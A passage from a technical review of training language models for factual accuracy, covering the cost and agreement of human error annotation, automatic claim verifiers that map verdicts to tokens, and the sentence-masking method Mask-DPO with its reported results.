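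Gao and colleagues describe reinforcement learning's standard compromise between the two extremes. Scoring a token by the immediate change in predicted value has low variance, but it is biased if the predictions are wrong. Scoring it by the final outcome has little bias but high variance. Generalized advantage estimation blends the two by weighting a change $k$ steps later by $\lambda^k$ (ignoring the usual discount factor). When $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change counts, and when $\lambda = 1$, every change up to the end counts equally.

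It is unclear how much this matters for factual writing. Min and colleagues found more unsupported claims late in biographies, which could happen because early errors cause later ones or because models put well-known facts first. Sentence-only credit loses little in a list of independent facts, but it could lose a lot in an explanation or an argument.

### How much DPO can do alone

The evidence suggests that response-level DPO partly singles out false sentences. It pushes sentences in the right direction more often than not, and models trained with it become more accurate. However, it works slowly, and it is weakest for facts that appear in only a few pairs, as most facts in long-form answers do. Sentence labels should therefore mainly provide a cleaner signal from the same amount of data. They should help most when the two answers in a pair are close in precision, and least when one is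 mostly right and the other mostly wrong.

Nobody seems to have run the test that would settle this question. The test would compute the log-ratio of each sentence in new answers from a model trained with ordinary DPO on factuality pairs, then compare the log-ratios with human judgments of whether each sentence is true. The log-ratios would take very little compute, so the main expense would be the human judgments.

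## What human labels on individual errors cost and how well annotators agree

The most direct way to find the false sentences in an answer is to pay people to mark them. Most human preference data instead comes from people who read several whole answers and choose the better ones. A group of workers who did both tasks needed about six minutes for each. Disagreement between annotators is a bigger problem than cost. Two annotators usually agree on which sentences contain a factual error, but often disagree on which words are wrong.

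### One group of workers, two jobs

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected both kinds of label for the QA-Feedback dataset. It pairs ambiguous factual questions, such as when France joined the American Revolution, with Wikipedia passages that help answer them. A small language model, T5-large, wrote the answers. The researchers tested about 70 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on five practice questions and hired the best 15.

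In the first job, a worker marked the errors in one answer. There were three types:

- irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text
- facts that the passages contradict or do not mention
- missing information that the passages contain

Workers marked each error of the first two types as a separate span, which had to be as short as possible and contain only one piece of information. For a contradicted fact, they also entered the number of the passage sentence that contradicts it. Spans could not overlap, and irrelevance took priority, so workers did not check whether an off-topic statement was true. Missing information applied to the answer as a whole, and workers listed the passage sentences that the answer should have used. Finally, they corrected the answer with as few edits as possible. (Corrections like these can also serve as chosen answers in training pairs.)

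The priority rule matters for anyone using the data for factuality training. Annotators labeled only 24% of the marked spans as factual errors, but the other 76% probably include some false statements that were labeled off-topic because they were both.

In the second job, the same workers saw four answers to a question and judged all six pairs, with ties allowed. They were told to consider every error they could find, but they did not mark any. Both jobs paid $1.50 per question, plus a bonus of $0.30 if there were three or more passages to read. This came to $1.65 per question on average, or $16.50 an hour.

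Wu and colleagues conclude that marking errors costs no more than collecting preferences. This is true per question, but marking errors covers only one answer, while collecting preferences covers four. Workers could also see a human-written reference answer, which probably made missing information easier to spot. Marking might take longer without it.

Two workers marked the same answer for 300 of the questions. They seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of a span, but they did much better on larger units of text:

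| Type of error | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed more on each error type than on which of two answers was better, but they give no agreement figure for the comparisons. They think this is because the error types are defined more concretely than overall quality.

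### Disagreement about where an error is

*RAGTruth* shows why it is hard to decide where an error begins and ends. For this dataset, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark unsupported words in nearly 18,000 answers that models wrote from source texts. One source text recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. One model suggested an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the published annotation marks all eleven words.

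Another careful annotator might mark only the two numbers, because changing them to 24 and 30 would fix the sentence. A third might mark "for the best pictures", because deleting it would too. The second and third annotators' marks would share no words, although all three annotators understand the error and know which sentence it is in.

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two sets of marked words, $A$ and $B$, in one of two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words that both annotators marked by the number that at least one of them marked. F1 divides the shared words by the average size of the two sets:

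$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}.$$

In the ultrasound example, the first two annotators have an IoU of 2/11, or 0.18, and an F1 of 0.31.

Published agreement figures vary a lot with the task. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people who marked translation errors reached an F1 of at most 0.51, or an IoU of about 0.34. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) reports an average IoU of 0.77 for three annotators who marked 100 answers. Their task was easier because most answers in the dataset contain a single false span of fewer than five words, and annotators were told to compare each answer with a correct one.

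Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, separately measure how well annotators agree on whether an answer to a question about a photograph contains a hallucination, on its type and on its location. In one example, a model claimed in French that a black sheep was grazing, and all three annotators decided that it had invented something not in the picture. One marked four short phrases, another marked two longer stretches and the third marked the whole answer. The annotators agreed completely on the existence and type of the error, but the average intersection over union (IoU) of their marks was only about 0.59.

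### Labelling sentences instead of words

Because boundaries were unreliable, Wu and colleagues turned the marked spans into labels for larger units. They labeled a sentence false if it overlapped with any factual error that a worker had marked. Under this rule, all three annotators in the ultrasound example would produce the same label. They also discarded irrelevance marks of fewer than five words, most of which contained little information or came from very strict workers.

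Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, asked annotators to mark error spans and assign each to one of six types. But they test detection systems only on whether they find the right error types in each sentence, because they consider span marking too subjective. Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH*, label whole sentences and ask for a correction to each false one, such as replacing one book title with another. The correction shows which words were wrong without anyone having to decide where a span begins and ends.

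Sentence labels have the disadvantage of also covering correct words, such as "Chemistry" in the Curie sentence with the wrong year. Majority voting is one way to keep labels on individual words. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), a token counts as hallucinated if at least two of three annotators marked it. Mickus and colleagues instead publish the share of annotators who marked each stretch of text. In the French answer, this share is 1 for "mouton noir" (black sheep) and 0.33 for the article before it. A training method could use these shares as weights, so that the words everyone marked count most.

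### Disagreement about whether there is an error

Larger units only help if annotators agree that something in the sentence is false. In RAGTruth, the two annotators agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination for 91.8% of answers, but at the span level they were consistent for only 78.8%. If their marks differed considerably, the answer went to a third review.

In another study, annotators disagreed more about the basic verdict. Min and colleagues had two freelancers check the same claims in a tenth of their biographies, and the two agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model that wrote them. The researchers attributed 21% of the disagreements to annotator mistakes and about 70% to claims that are debatable. For example, one biography called Gerhard Fischer an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article does too, but the text says Alexander Graham Bell had invented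 a metal detector decades before Fischer patented one. Another biography called the actor Chadwick Boseman a producer, which depends on whether producing one music video is enough.

Annotators also disagree because they miss things in long source texts. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, collected sentence labels for answers based on documents of up to 94,000 characters. Even after two rounds of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the second figure should be at least 92%, so some sentences probably mislead both annotators in the same way. The researchers collected up to six votes per sentence to improve the labels.

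Untrained crowd workers can do much worse. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers paid 124 people to mark errors in short texts based on longer descriptions, and only 24% passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed a sample of the marked spans and found that slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers marked whatever they could not quickly find in the source. Training on labels like these would teach a model to avoid true statements, and labeling whole sentences instead of words would not help.

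Experts also disagree about labels. In the reproduction study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them.

### Why the agreement figures are hard to compare

These studies report agreement on at least three different scales. Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

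$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators labeled at random, each using the labels at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply similar corrections for more than two annotators.

Suppose two people each mark five words in a 100-word answer, and two of those words are the same. They made the same decision about 94 words, so their raw agreement is 94%. But 92 of those are words that neither person marked, and kappa is only 0.37. IoU, which excludes the words neither marked, is 0.25.

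Kappa can also be low when errors are rare, even if annotators usually agree. In *ragR* (2026), two annotators disagreed about only one of 30 statements, but their kappa was 0 because one of them had accepted all 30. *SpanUQ* (2026) is a less extreme and more typical case. Its annotators judged 2,000 spans that the researchers had already picked out, so they could not disagree about boundaries. They agreed on 89.4% of the spans, with a kappa of 0.62.

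In QA-Feedback, factual errors appear in about 32% of the sentences with a factual label, relevance errors in 48% of the sentence parts with a relevance label, and missing information in 75% of the answers. If the workers who marked the 300 shared answers found errors at those rates, kappa is about 0.82 for factual errors, 0.66 for relevance and 0.60 for missing information. Missing information drops from second place to last on this scale because workers marked answers incomplete so often that they would frequently have agreed by chance. The estimate for factual errors is probably a little high, since the 32% leaves out sentences that contain only relevance errors.

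Some papers don't make clear which agreement measure they use. Mishra and colleagues introduce their figures as Cohen's kappa but report "75.1% agreement" on whether a sentence contains an error and 60.3% on the exact type. The difference matters because a kappa of 0.75 would be good, but 75% raw agreement on a yes-or-no question could be poor.

When annotators choose between two whole answers and cannot call a tie, they agree by chance about 50% of the time. The labellers whose comparisons trained OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 matched crowd workers' preferences in more than 80% of cases, but this is agreement between a model and people.

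The sentence verdicts in QA-Feedback appear more reliable than typical preferences, and Wu and colleagues found the same with their own workers. Much of the difference may come from what annotators were asked, though. InstructGPT's labellers judged overall quality on all kinds of requests, including creative writing, where there is often no right answer. People asked only which of two biographies is more accurate might agree more often. But questions about facts do not guarantee high agreement. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, three annotators per answer decided whether it contained any hallucination, and their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.39 to 0.55.

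### What other teams paid

The price of marking errors depends mostly on how much an annotator has to look up.

| Study | Job | Time per answer | Pay per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mark three types of error and correct the answer | 6 minutes | $1.65 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Mark spans and choose among six error types | 10 minutes | $3.50 |
| Min and colleagues | Check every claim against Wikipedia | | $4 |
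| Ji and colleagues | Find evidence for each sentence, classify and correct it | 20 minutes | |

The answers in the study by Ji and colleagues average fewer than three sentences, so annotators would have needed about seven minutes per sentence. The researchers decided this was too slow and had GPT-4 draft the labels, then paid people to check and correct them. GPT-4 and the human annotators chose the same error type for 87% of sentences, but this figure could be too high because people who start from a draft may overlook its mistakes.

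A yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer is cheaper than labels on individual errors. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) reports paying an annotation company $49 an hour for 25 hours. Five people judged each of 274 answers, which comes to about $0.89 per judgement. Individual annotators were not very consistent with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 for hallucinations, but their majority vote matched the researchers' own labels 90% of the time.

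Some published estimates of labelling costs are probably too low. Rykov and colleagues put the cost of labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth at about $3,000, which would pay for 120 hours at the annotators' rate of $25 an hour. Two people labelled each of the 5,934 answers, so each person would have had about 36 seconds per answer. The annotators saved time by seeing six answers to the same question on one page, but the answers average 119 words.

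### The cost of a usable label

Marking errors in QA-Feedback's 2,853 training answers cost about $4,700, and collecting preference comparisons cost about the same. The marking produced 5,011 sentences with a usable factual label, at $0.94 each, and the comparisons produced 14,981 preferences after the researchers dropped ties, at $0.31 each. By this count, a factual label on a sentence costs three times as much as a preference. But the money spent on marking also paid for about 15,400 relevance labels and a corrected version of every answer, and the answers were so short that each contributed fewer than two usable factual labels on average.

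Longer answers change the result. For an answer of ten sentences, the calculation below assumes that:

- marking the factual errors costs $4, as it did for the biographies in the study by Min and colleagues, which averaged between six and ten sentences
- comparing four such answers also costs $4, because the two jobs took equally long in QA-Feedback
- every sentence gets a factual verdict, while an eighth of the comparisons are ties, as in QA-Feedback

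Under the stricter standard in the last row, two people do each job, and only the labels they agree on count as usable. Its figures are based on assumed agreement rates of 92% for sentences and 73% for comparisons.

| | Marking one answer | Comparing four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Usable labels from one annotator | 10 | 5.25 |
| Cost per label | $0.40 | $0.76 |
| Cost per label that two annotators agree on | $0.87 | $2.09 |

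At equal prices, marking costs less per label than ranking once an answer has more than about five sentences. Ranking four answers from best to worst produces six pairwise comparisons, but these give less information than six separate labels because the three comparisons between neighbours determine the other three.

The assumption of equal prices is the weakest one, and it probably favours the comparisons. Someone who compares four long answers for accuracy in the time it takes to check one must be skipping most of the facts. Checking all four properly would cost about $16, or $3.05 per comparison. At that price it makes more sense to mark the errors in all four, which would give 40 sentence labels. Ranking the answers by their share of true sentences would then cost nothing extra. Preferences can't be turned into sentence labels in the same way, because they don't identify which sentence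 is false.

But most sentence labels only confirm that a sentence is true. If one sentence in ten is false, finding one error costs $4. For a more accurate model, with one false sentence in fifty, it costs $20. A second annotator doubles these costs. Rykov and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o marked the false spans in their dataset of about 70,000 answers for $535, less than a cent per answer. Those answers are short, though, and GPT-4o had the source passage and a correct answer to compare them with.

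## Automatic verdicts on claims and how they are mapped to words

Labelling sentences and claims takes almost no extra work when a verifier does it. Scoring an answer by its share of supported claims already requires a verdict on every claim. Finer methods keep these verdicts and only need to find the words that each one refers to.

Li and colleagues timed this step for BALTO, their reinforcement learning method. An open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, checks each answer against its source documents in a single call. One of their GRPO baselines uses this call to compute its reward, the share of correct claims. BALTO makes the same call but also asks for the exact words that are wrong. On a sample of 15 answers, the extra request added 0.12 seconds per answer, making checking 3% slower. They estimate that this lengthens a training step by about 1%.

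Mask-DPO, the sentence-masking method by Gu and colleagues, reuses labels on a larger scale. It samples 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions, about 257,000 in total. It then labels every sentence and pairs the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs would need all of these labels to rank the answers, so the mask adds no labelling. Human labels for these answers would have cost about $1 million at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid.

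If the response score comes from human preferences or from a reward model that gives one number per answer, finer labels require a separate verifier.

### From a claim back to its words

The rejected Curie biography contains the sentence "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921", in which only the year is wrong. Turning a verdict on this sentence into labels on its words takes up to five steps.

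**Extracting claims.** Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) split the answer into sentences before listing the claims in each one (*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*). They found that this produces finer claims. It also records which sentence each claim came from. The Curie sentence contains two claims, one about the prize and one about the year.

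A model can rewrite the claims to stand alone, as "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1921". Web search needs this because a query about what "she" won would find nothing useful. But the new wording no longer appears in the answer. The rewriting model might also correct the year to 1911 without being asked. The verifier would then approve a claim that the answer never made, and the wrong year would get credit. To prevent such corrections, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the model copy claims word for word. Copying works well when the evidence is a document that the verifier already has. For web search, a developer could keep both versions, using the rewritten claim to search and the copied one to find the matching words in the answer.

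Verifiers often use more than two labels, which developers then merge. Mask-DPO (Gu et al.) takes its sentence labels from ANAH-v2, a model that sorts sentences into "no facts", "no hallucination", "contradictory" and "unverifiable". It counts the first two as correct and the last two as false. This means a sentence like "I hope this helps" counts as correct, and a true statement that the reference document doesn't mention counts as false.

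To find the words that express a claim, Wen and colleagues match the claim to its sentence by using the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words or characters that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For the claim about the year, the match is "won … Nobel Prize in 1921". They then locate the sentence in the answer by using the longest common substring, which allows no gaps. BALTO instead asks the verifier to copy the wrong words exactly. BALTO then searches the answer for those words and, if it finds no exact match, searches again ignoring formatting marks, spaces and finally punctuation. If the verifier paraphrases anyway, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) restores the original wording before marking any tokens.

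The training loss applies to tokens, so BALTO labels every token that overlaps the matched characters. The same text can split into tokens in more than one way, so re-encoding the answer may give different tokens from those the policy generated. When this happens, BALTO decodes the original tokens step by step to find which characters each one covers.

The benchmark *MUCH* (2025) cuts the answer into claims at punctuation marks and common short words, so the position of every claim is known without a search. Because these claims are pieces of the original text, they may not make sense on their own.

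**Resolving overlaps.** The words "won" and "Nobel Prize" belong to both Curie claims, one true and one false. In BALTO, a token gets a negative label if it is among the wrong words of any claim. Otherwise, it gets a positive label if it belongs to a supported claim, and no label if it does not.

Sentence-level methods have to combine the verdicts on a sentence's claims into one. FactAlign (Huang and Chen) treats a sentence as undesirable if any claim in it is unsupported.

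### How much of the sentence to blame

For the Curie sentence, the choice of width changes the labels on most of the words:

| Width | Negative label | Positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | the whole sentence | none |
| Whole claim | "won", "Nobel Prize", "in 1921" | "the", "in Chemistry" |
| Wrong words only | "1921" | "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" |

(The last two rows use the rewritten claims, match them as Wen and colleagues do, and let negative labels win where claims overlap.)

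Sentence labels are the easiest to produce, since claims don't have to be located in the text. They are also harsher on longer sentences. If 90% of claims are true and errors are independent, 34% of four-claim sentences contain at least one error. FactAlign would mark all of these sentences as undesirable, although most of the claims in them are true.

Mask-DPO uses sentence labels partly because Gu and colleagues knew of no annotator that could label clauses or phrases, though they expected those finer labels to work better. The annotator ANAH-v2 has only 7 billion parameters, but *ANAH-v2* (2024) reports that the model outperforms GPT-4 on several benchmarks for detecting hallucinations. It follows an earlier annotator that Ji and colleagues trained on about 12,000 sentence labels.

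The choice of annotator may matter as much as the mask. When Gu and colleagues trained with FactTune, which ranks whole answers by their FActScore, 56.8% of the model's sentences were correct. Ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 reached 68.4%, a larger difference than the nine points that masking added. However, ANAH-v2 also graded this test. With FActScore as the grader, the two models scored 22.7% and 23.4%, so the advantage may come largely from learning what ANAH-v2 accepts.

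BALTO uses the narrowest labels. If an answer claims that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the percentage is wrong, BALTO penalises "11.4%" and not the rest of the claim.

Even when the error is a number, it is not always obvious which tokens to mark. *MUCH* gives the example of a wrong dollar amount that spans four tokens, including the dollar sign and a comma. Those two tokens could also appear in the correct amount, so whether to mark them is arbitrary. A claim that the model made up entirely may have no smaller wrong part. When BALTO cannot isolate the error, it penalises the whole claim.

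Li and colleagues tested the effect of width by training Qwen3-8B on the financial questions in FinLLM-Eval. They combine two measures into a Q-Score:

- faithfulness, which in this paper is the share of answers without any hallucinated claim
- informativeness, the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question

The Q-Score is the product of faithfulness and informativeness. Penalising whole claims instead of only the wrong words lowered faithfulness from 92.5% to 82.4% and informativeness from 57.9% to 46.8%, so the Q-Score fell from 53.6 to 38.6.

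This is strong evidence for narrow labels on this task, but it may overstate the effect of width. BALTO gives supported tokens positive credit equal in total to the penalties. If the researchers kept this rule, widening a penalty from two tokens to a twelve-token claim multiplied both totals by six, before BALTO divides by the number of tokens that receive credit. Stronger updates could therefore account for some of the damage.

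The "whole claims" in this test may also have been long, since the verifier's instructions were to extract "informational sentences" and some of these were probably complete sentences. Many errors in financial answers are single wrong figures, which suits narrow labels. If a biography invented a person's career, there would be less correct text for a narrow label to leave out.

### Calls and prices

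Automatic labels are inexpensive, but methods vary a lot in how many language model calls they need. The table estimates the calls for an answer with ten sentences and 44 claims, the density Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's biographies. It assumes a separate call for each step unless the paper combines steps.

| Source of the method | Model that checks | Evidence | Calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
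| Huang and Chen | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wikipedia, up to two searches per claim | up to 186 |
| Wen and colleagues | the policy itself | retrieved Wikipedia passages | 89 |
| Gu and colleagues | ANAH-v2 | a reference document for the question | up to 30 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | documents in the prompt | 1 |

FactAlign uses one call to break each sentence into claims. Each claim then needs one call for rewriting, up to two for search queries and one for the verdict. Huang and Chen estimate that a full evaluation run with the same kind of pipeline costs $25 in API fees. That amount would pay people to check about six answers at $4 each.

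Wen and colleagues use one model call to extract the claims and two more for each claim, one to judge whether it is true and one to judge how informative it is. The model being trained does its own checking, so they don't need a larger model to produce the labels. A full training run takes about three hours on a machine with eight GPUs. But they warn that a model that judges itself may approve its own mistakes.

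### How often the verdicts are wrong

Li and colleagues compared their verifier with human annotations on 90 samples, 30 from each of three datasets. Precision is the share of the verifier's findings that were right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it found.

| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging which claims are hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
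| Locating the wrong tokens | 94.6% | 89.8% |

The weakest figure is the precision of the verdicts, as almost one in five of the claims that the verifier called hallucinated was faithful. The step that locates the wrong words was more accurate than one might expect from how often people disagree about boundaries, but it was scored only on claims that the verifier had correctly called hallucinated. If a false alarm covers about as many tokens as a real error, about 77% of the tokens that BALTO penalises are wrong.

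To find out how much such mistakes matter, the researchers corrupted the labels on purpose and trained again on FinLLM-Eval:

| Labels | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| 20% of hallucinated tokens escape the penalty | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
| 20% of faithful tokens get a penalty | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

Mislabelling faithful tokens did about four times as much damage as missing hallucinated ones and left the Q-Score slightly below the untrained model's 34.6.

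Much of this difference comes from how many tokens each kind of mistake affects. Suppose a 300-token answer has eight wrong tokens and 150 in supported claims. Missing 20% of the wrong tokens removes one or two penalties, while mislabelling 20% of the supported tokens adds 30 undeserved ones, almost four for every real error. The missed errors may even have done more harm per wrong label. But supported claims usually outnumber false ones in this kind of task, so a verifier equally unreliable on both will produce far more false rejections than false acceptances.

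A false rejection also trains the model against a correct statement and takes away that statement's positive credit. The model can respond by saying less, which fits the fall in informativeness. Missed errors in this test only escaped the penalty. Outside the test, a false claim that BALTO's verifier accepts counts as supported, so it gets positive credit whenever the verifier finds another error in the same answer. FactAlign's training also reinforces sentences that the verifier wrongly accepts. The test may therefore understate the harm from missed errors in both methods.

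FactAlign's rule for sentences also raises the rate of false rejections. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, independently of one another, a sentence with four true claims has a 34% chance of failing.

### Verdicts that depend on web search

The verifier in BALTO is given the relevant documents. Checking a biography against the web is harder, and the resulting errors are mostly false rejections. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, the metric by Song and colleagues, on 300 claims from six models. VeriScore had accepted half of the claims and rejected the rest. Two of the researchers judged each claim from up to ten search results, without seeing VeriScore's verdict. They counted a claim as unsupported if the results did not settle it.

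The two researchers gave the same label to 203 claims. On these, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The benchmark is not very reliable, since the researchers' agreement had a kappa of only 0.50. The claims they disagreed about were probably harder, so leaving them out may make VeriScore look more accurate than it is.

This audit counts as false rejections only claims that the search results did support. It leaves out true claims for which the search found no evidence, and the number of those depends on the source. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Huang and Chen also found that rejections depend on the source more than acceptances do. They compared their Wikipedia-based verifier with SAFE, a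 similar system that uses Google, and the correlation was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones.

A rough calculation shows how serious this could be for training. In the same reproduction study, VeriScore accepted an average of 12.0 claims per biography by the untrained model and rejected 15.6. If the audit's error rates apply, about 17 of these claims had support in the search results, and VeriScore rejected five or six of those. That is nearly a third, compared with 20% in BALTO's noise test. For BALTO's own verifier, a similar estimate gives a false rejection rate of about 2% if 10% of all claims are hallucinated, and about 9% if 30% are.

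The comparison is only approximate because the two studies cover different tasks. BALTO's noise test used random errors on financial questions with the evidence supplied, whereas VeriScore's errors are unlikely to be random. They are probably more common in biographies of obscure people, who have little coverage online, so a model trained on such labels might learn to avoid true but poorly documented facts. The audit matters for training as well as evaluation because one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced uses VeriScore's verdicts as its reward.

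Asking the verifier several times can remove some of the random errors, which is why *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* has the same model critique each answer repeatedly. Repetition does not help when the search never finds the relevant evidence.

Another option is to penalise only claims that the evidence contradicts, and to mask those it neither supports nor contradicts. This would prevent most penalties on true but undocumented claims. However, Song and colleagues found that search results rarely contradict a claim outright, so very few penalties of any kind would remain.

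## Masking sentences inside a preference pair: Mask-DPO

Mask-DPO (Gu et al., ICLR 2025) makes a small change to response-level DPO. It still trains on pairs of whole answers, but it leaves out of the loss the false sentences in the chosen answer and the true sentences in the rejected one, which plain DPO would push in the wrong direction. On the researchers' own test questions, this raised the share of correct sentences by nine points over plain DPO, though a different grader found a gain of only two points.

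### From sampled answers to a masked loss

The policy samples 32 answers to each training question at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the answers vary. ANAH-v2 then labels every sentence. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest share becomes the rejected answer.

Gu and colleagues discard a pair if the two answers are the same, if the chosen answer has no correct sentence, or if the rejected answer has no false one. In the last two cases the mask would leave one side of the pair empty. The filter therefore removes questions that the model always gets entirely wrong or entirely right.

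Let $a_i = 0$ if sentence $i$ is correct and $a_i = 1$ if it is false. The masked log-ratios of the two answers are

$$M_w = \sum_{i:\,a_i = 0} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s^w_i \mid x, s^w_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^w_i \mid x, s^w_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j:\,a_j = 1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s^l_j \mid x, s^l_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^l_j \mid x, s^l_{<j})},$$

and the loss has the same form as before:

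$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta M_w - \beta M_l)\big].$$

The paper doesn't report how much text the mask deletes, but its test results allow a rough estimate. On the test questions, 76% of sentences were correct in the best of 32 answers from the untrained model, compared with 48% in a single sampled answer. If the training questions are similar, the mask deletes about a quarter of each chosen answer. If the worst answers are also as far below the average as the best are above it, the mask deletes about a fifth of each rejected answer.

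### The Curie pair under both losses

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is 0 and both losses equal $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose that some training has since produced these log-ratios, which are invented for illustration:

| Sentence | Verdict | Log-ratio | Adds to plain DPO's gap | Adds to the masked gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: born in Warsaw | true | +2 | 2 | 2 |
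| Chosen: discovered radium | true | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chosen: Chemistry prize in 1911 | true | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chosen: died in Paris | false | +4 | 4 | masked |
| Rejected: born in Kraków | false | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected: discovered uranium | false | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rejected: Physics prize in 1903 | true | −5 | 5 | masked |
| Rejected: Chemistry prize in 1921 | false | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 18 | 9 |

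Half of plain DPO's gap comes from the false sentence about Paris becoming more likely and the true one about 1903 becoming less likely. Both changes are for the worse. With $\beta = 0.1$, the plain loss is 0.15 and the masked loss is 0.34. If the log-ratio of "She died in Paris" rose from 4 to 10, the plain loss would fall to 0.09 and the masked loss would not change.

In the next training step, plain DPO multiplies the gradients of all eight sentences by 0.014, including two with the wrong sign. Mask-DPO leaves those two out and multiplies the other six by 0.029. The mask therefore removes the gradients with the wrong sign and keeps the correct ones larger for longer, because a gap with fewer terms usually grows more slowly.

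The mask also lets training use sentences that appear in both answers. If both biographies contained the false sentence "She died in Paris", plain DPO would raise its probability in the preferred answer and lower it in the other, and these effects would largely cancel. Mask-DPO only lowers the probability of a shared false sentence, and only raises that of a shared true one.

### What the mask added

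Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others that shared no topics with the training set. To isolate the effect of the mask, they also trained the same model on the same pairs with plain DPO. The figures for the trained models are averages over five repetitions.

| Model | Correct sentences (ANAH-v2) | FActScore | Supported facts per answer | Unsupported facts per answer |
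|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 49.19% | 19.43% | 5.95 | 21.29 |
| Llama 8B, plain DPO | 68.44% | 23.43% | 5.71 | 18.98 |
| Llama 8B, Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% | 5.90 | 18.59 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 53.44% | 21.92% | 6.81 | 22.17 |

(The last two columns use FActScore's verdicts.)

ANAH-v2 also supplied the training labels, so it is not an independent grader. Masking raised the score by 9.1 points when ANAH-v2 was the grader, but by only 2.1 with FActScore. It added only about 0.2 supported facts per answer and removed 0.4 unsupported ones, in answers with about 25 facts.

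FActScore may understate the improvement, though. It rejects more than three quarters of the facts in these answers, even those from the 70-billion-parameter model, so it is probably too strict on this kind of question. The two untrained Llama models give a rough way to compare the scales. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 4.3 points on ANAH-v2 and 2.5 on FActScore. Masking adds about twice as much as that on ANAH-v2 and slightly less than that on FActScore. On both scales, about a third of the total improvement came from the mask and the rest from plain DPO.

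A run that masked the same number of sentences at random would show how much of the gain depends on the verdicts and how much on the stronger pushes, but the paper has no such run. It does compare Mask-DPO with three other variants of DPO, which have no verdicts on sentences:

- TDPO, which limits drift from the reference model token by token, reached 71.0% on ANAH-v2.
- DPOP, which adds a penalty if the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, reached 67.1%.
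- SePO, which trains only on tokens that another model scores as important, reached 58.5%. Gu and colleagues suspect that this other model suffered from having no training on their task.

Plain DPO scored 68.4%, so treating tokens differently did little for accuracy without information about which statements are true.

Mask-DPO had mixed effects on other abilities. The score on MATH, which uses competition problems, fell from 52.7 to 47.7, while the score on GPQA, which uses hard science questions, rose from 26.8 to 31.8. Three other maths and coding scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Gu and colleagues call these effects marginal, but the five-point fall on MATH seems too large for that description. They don't report the same scores for plain DPO, so it's unclear whether the mask caused the changes.

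### More accurate biographies with fewer facts

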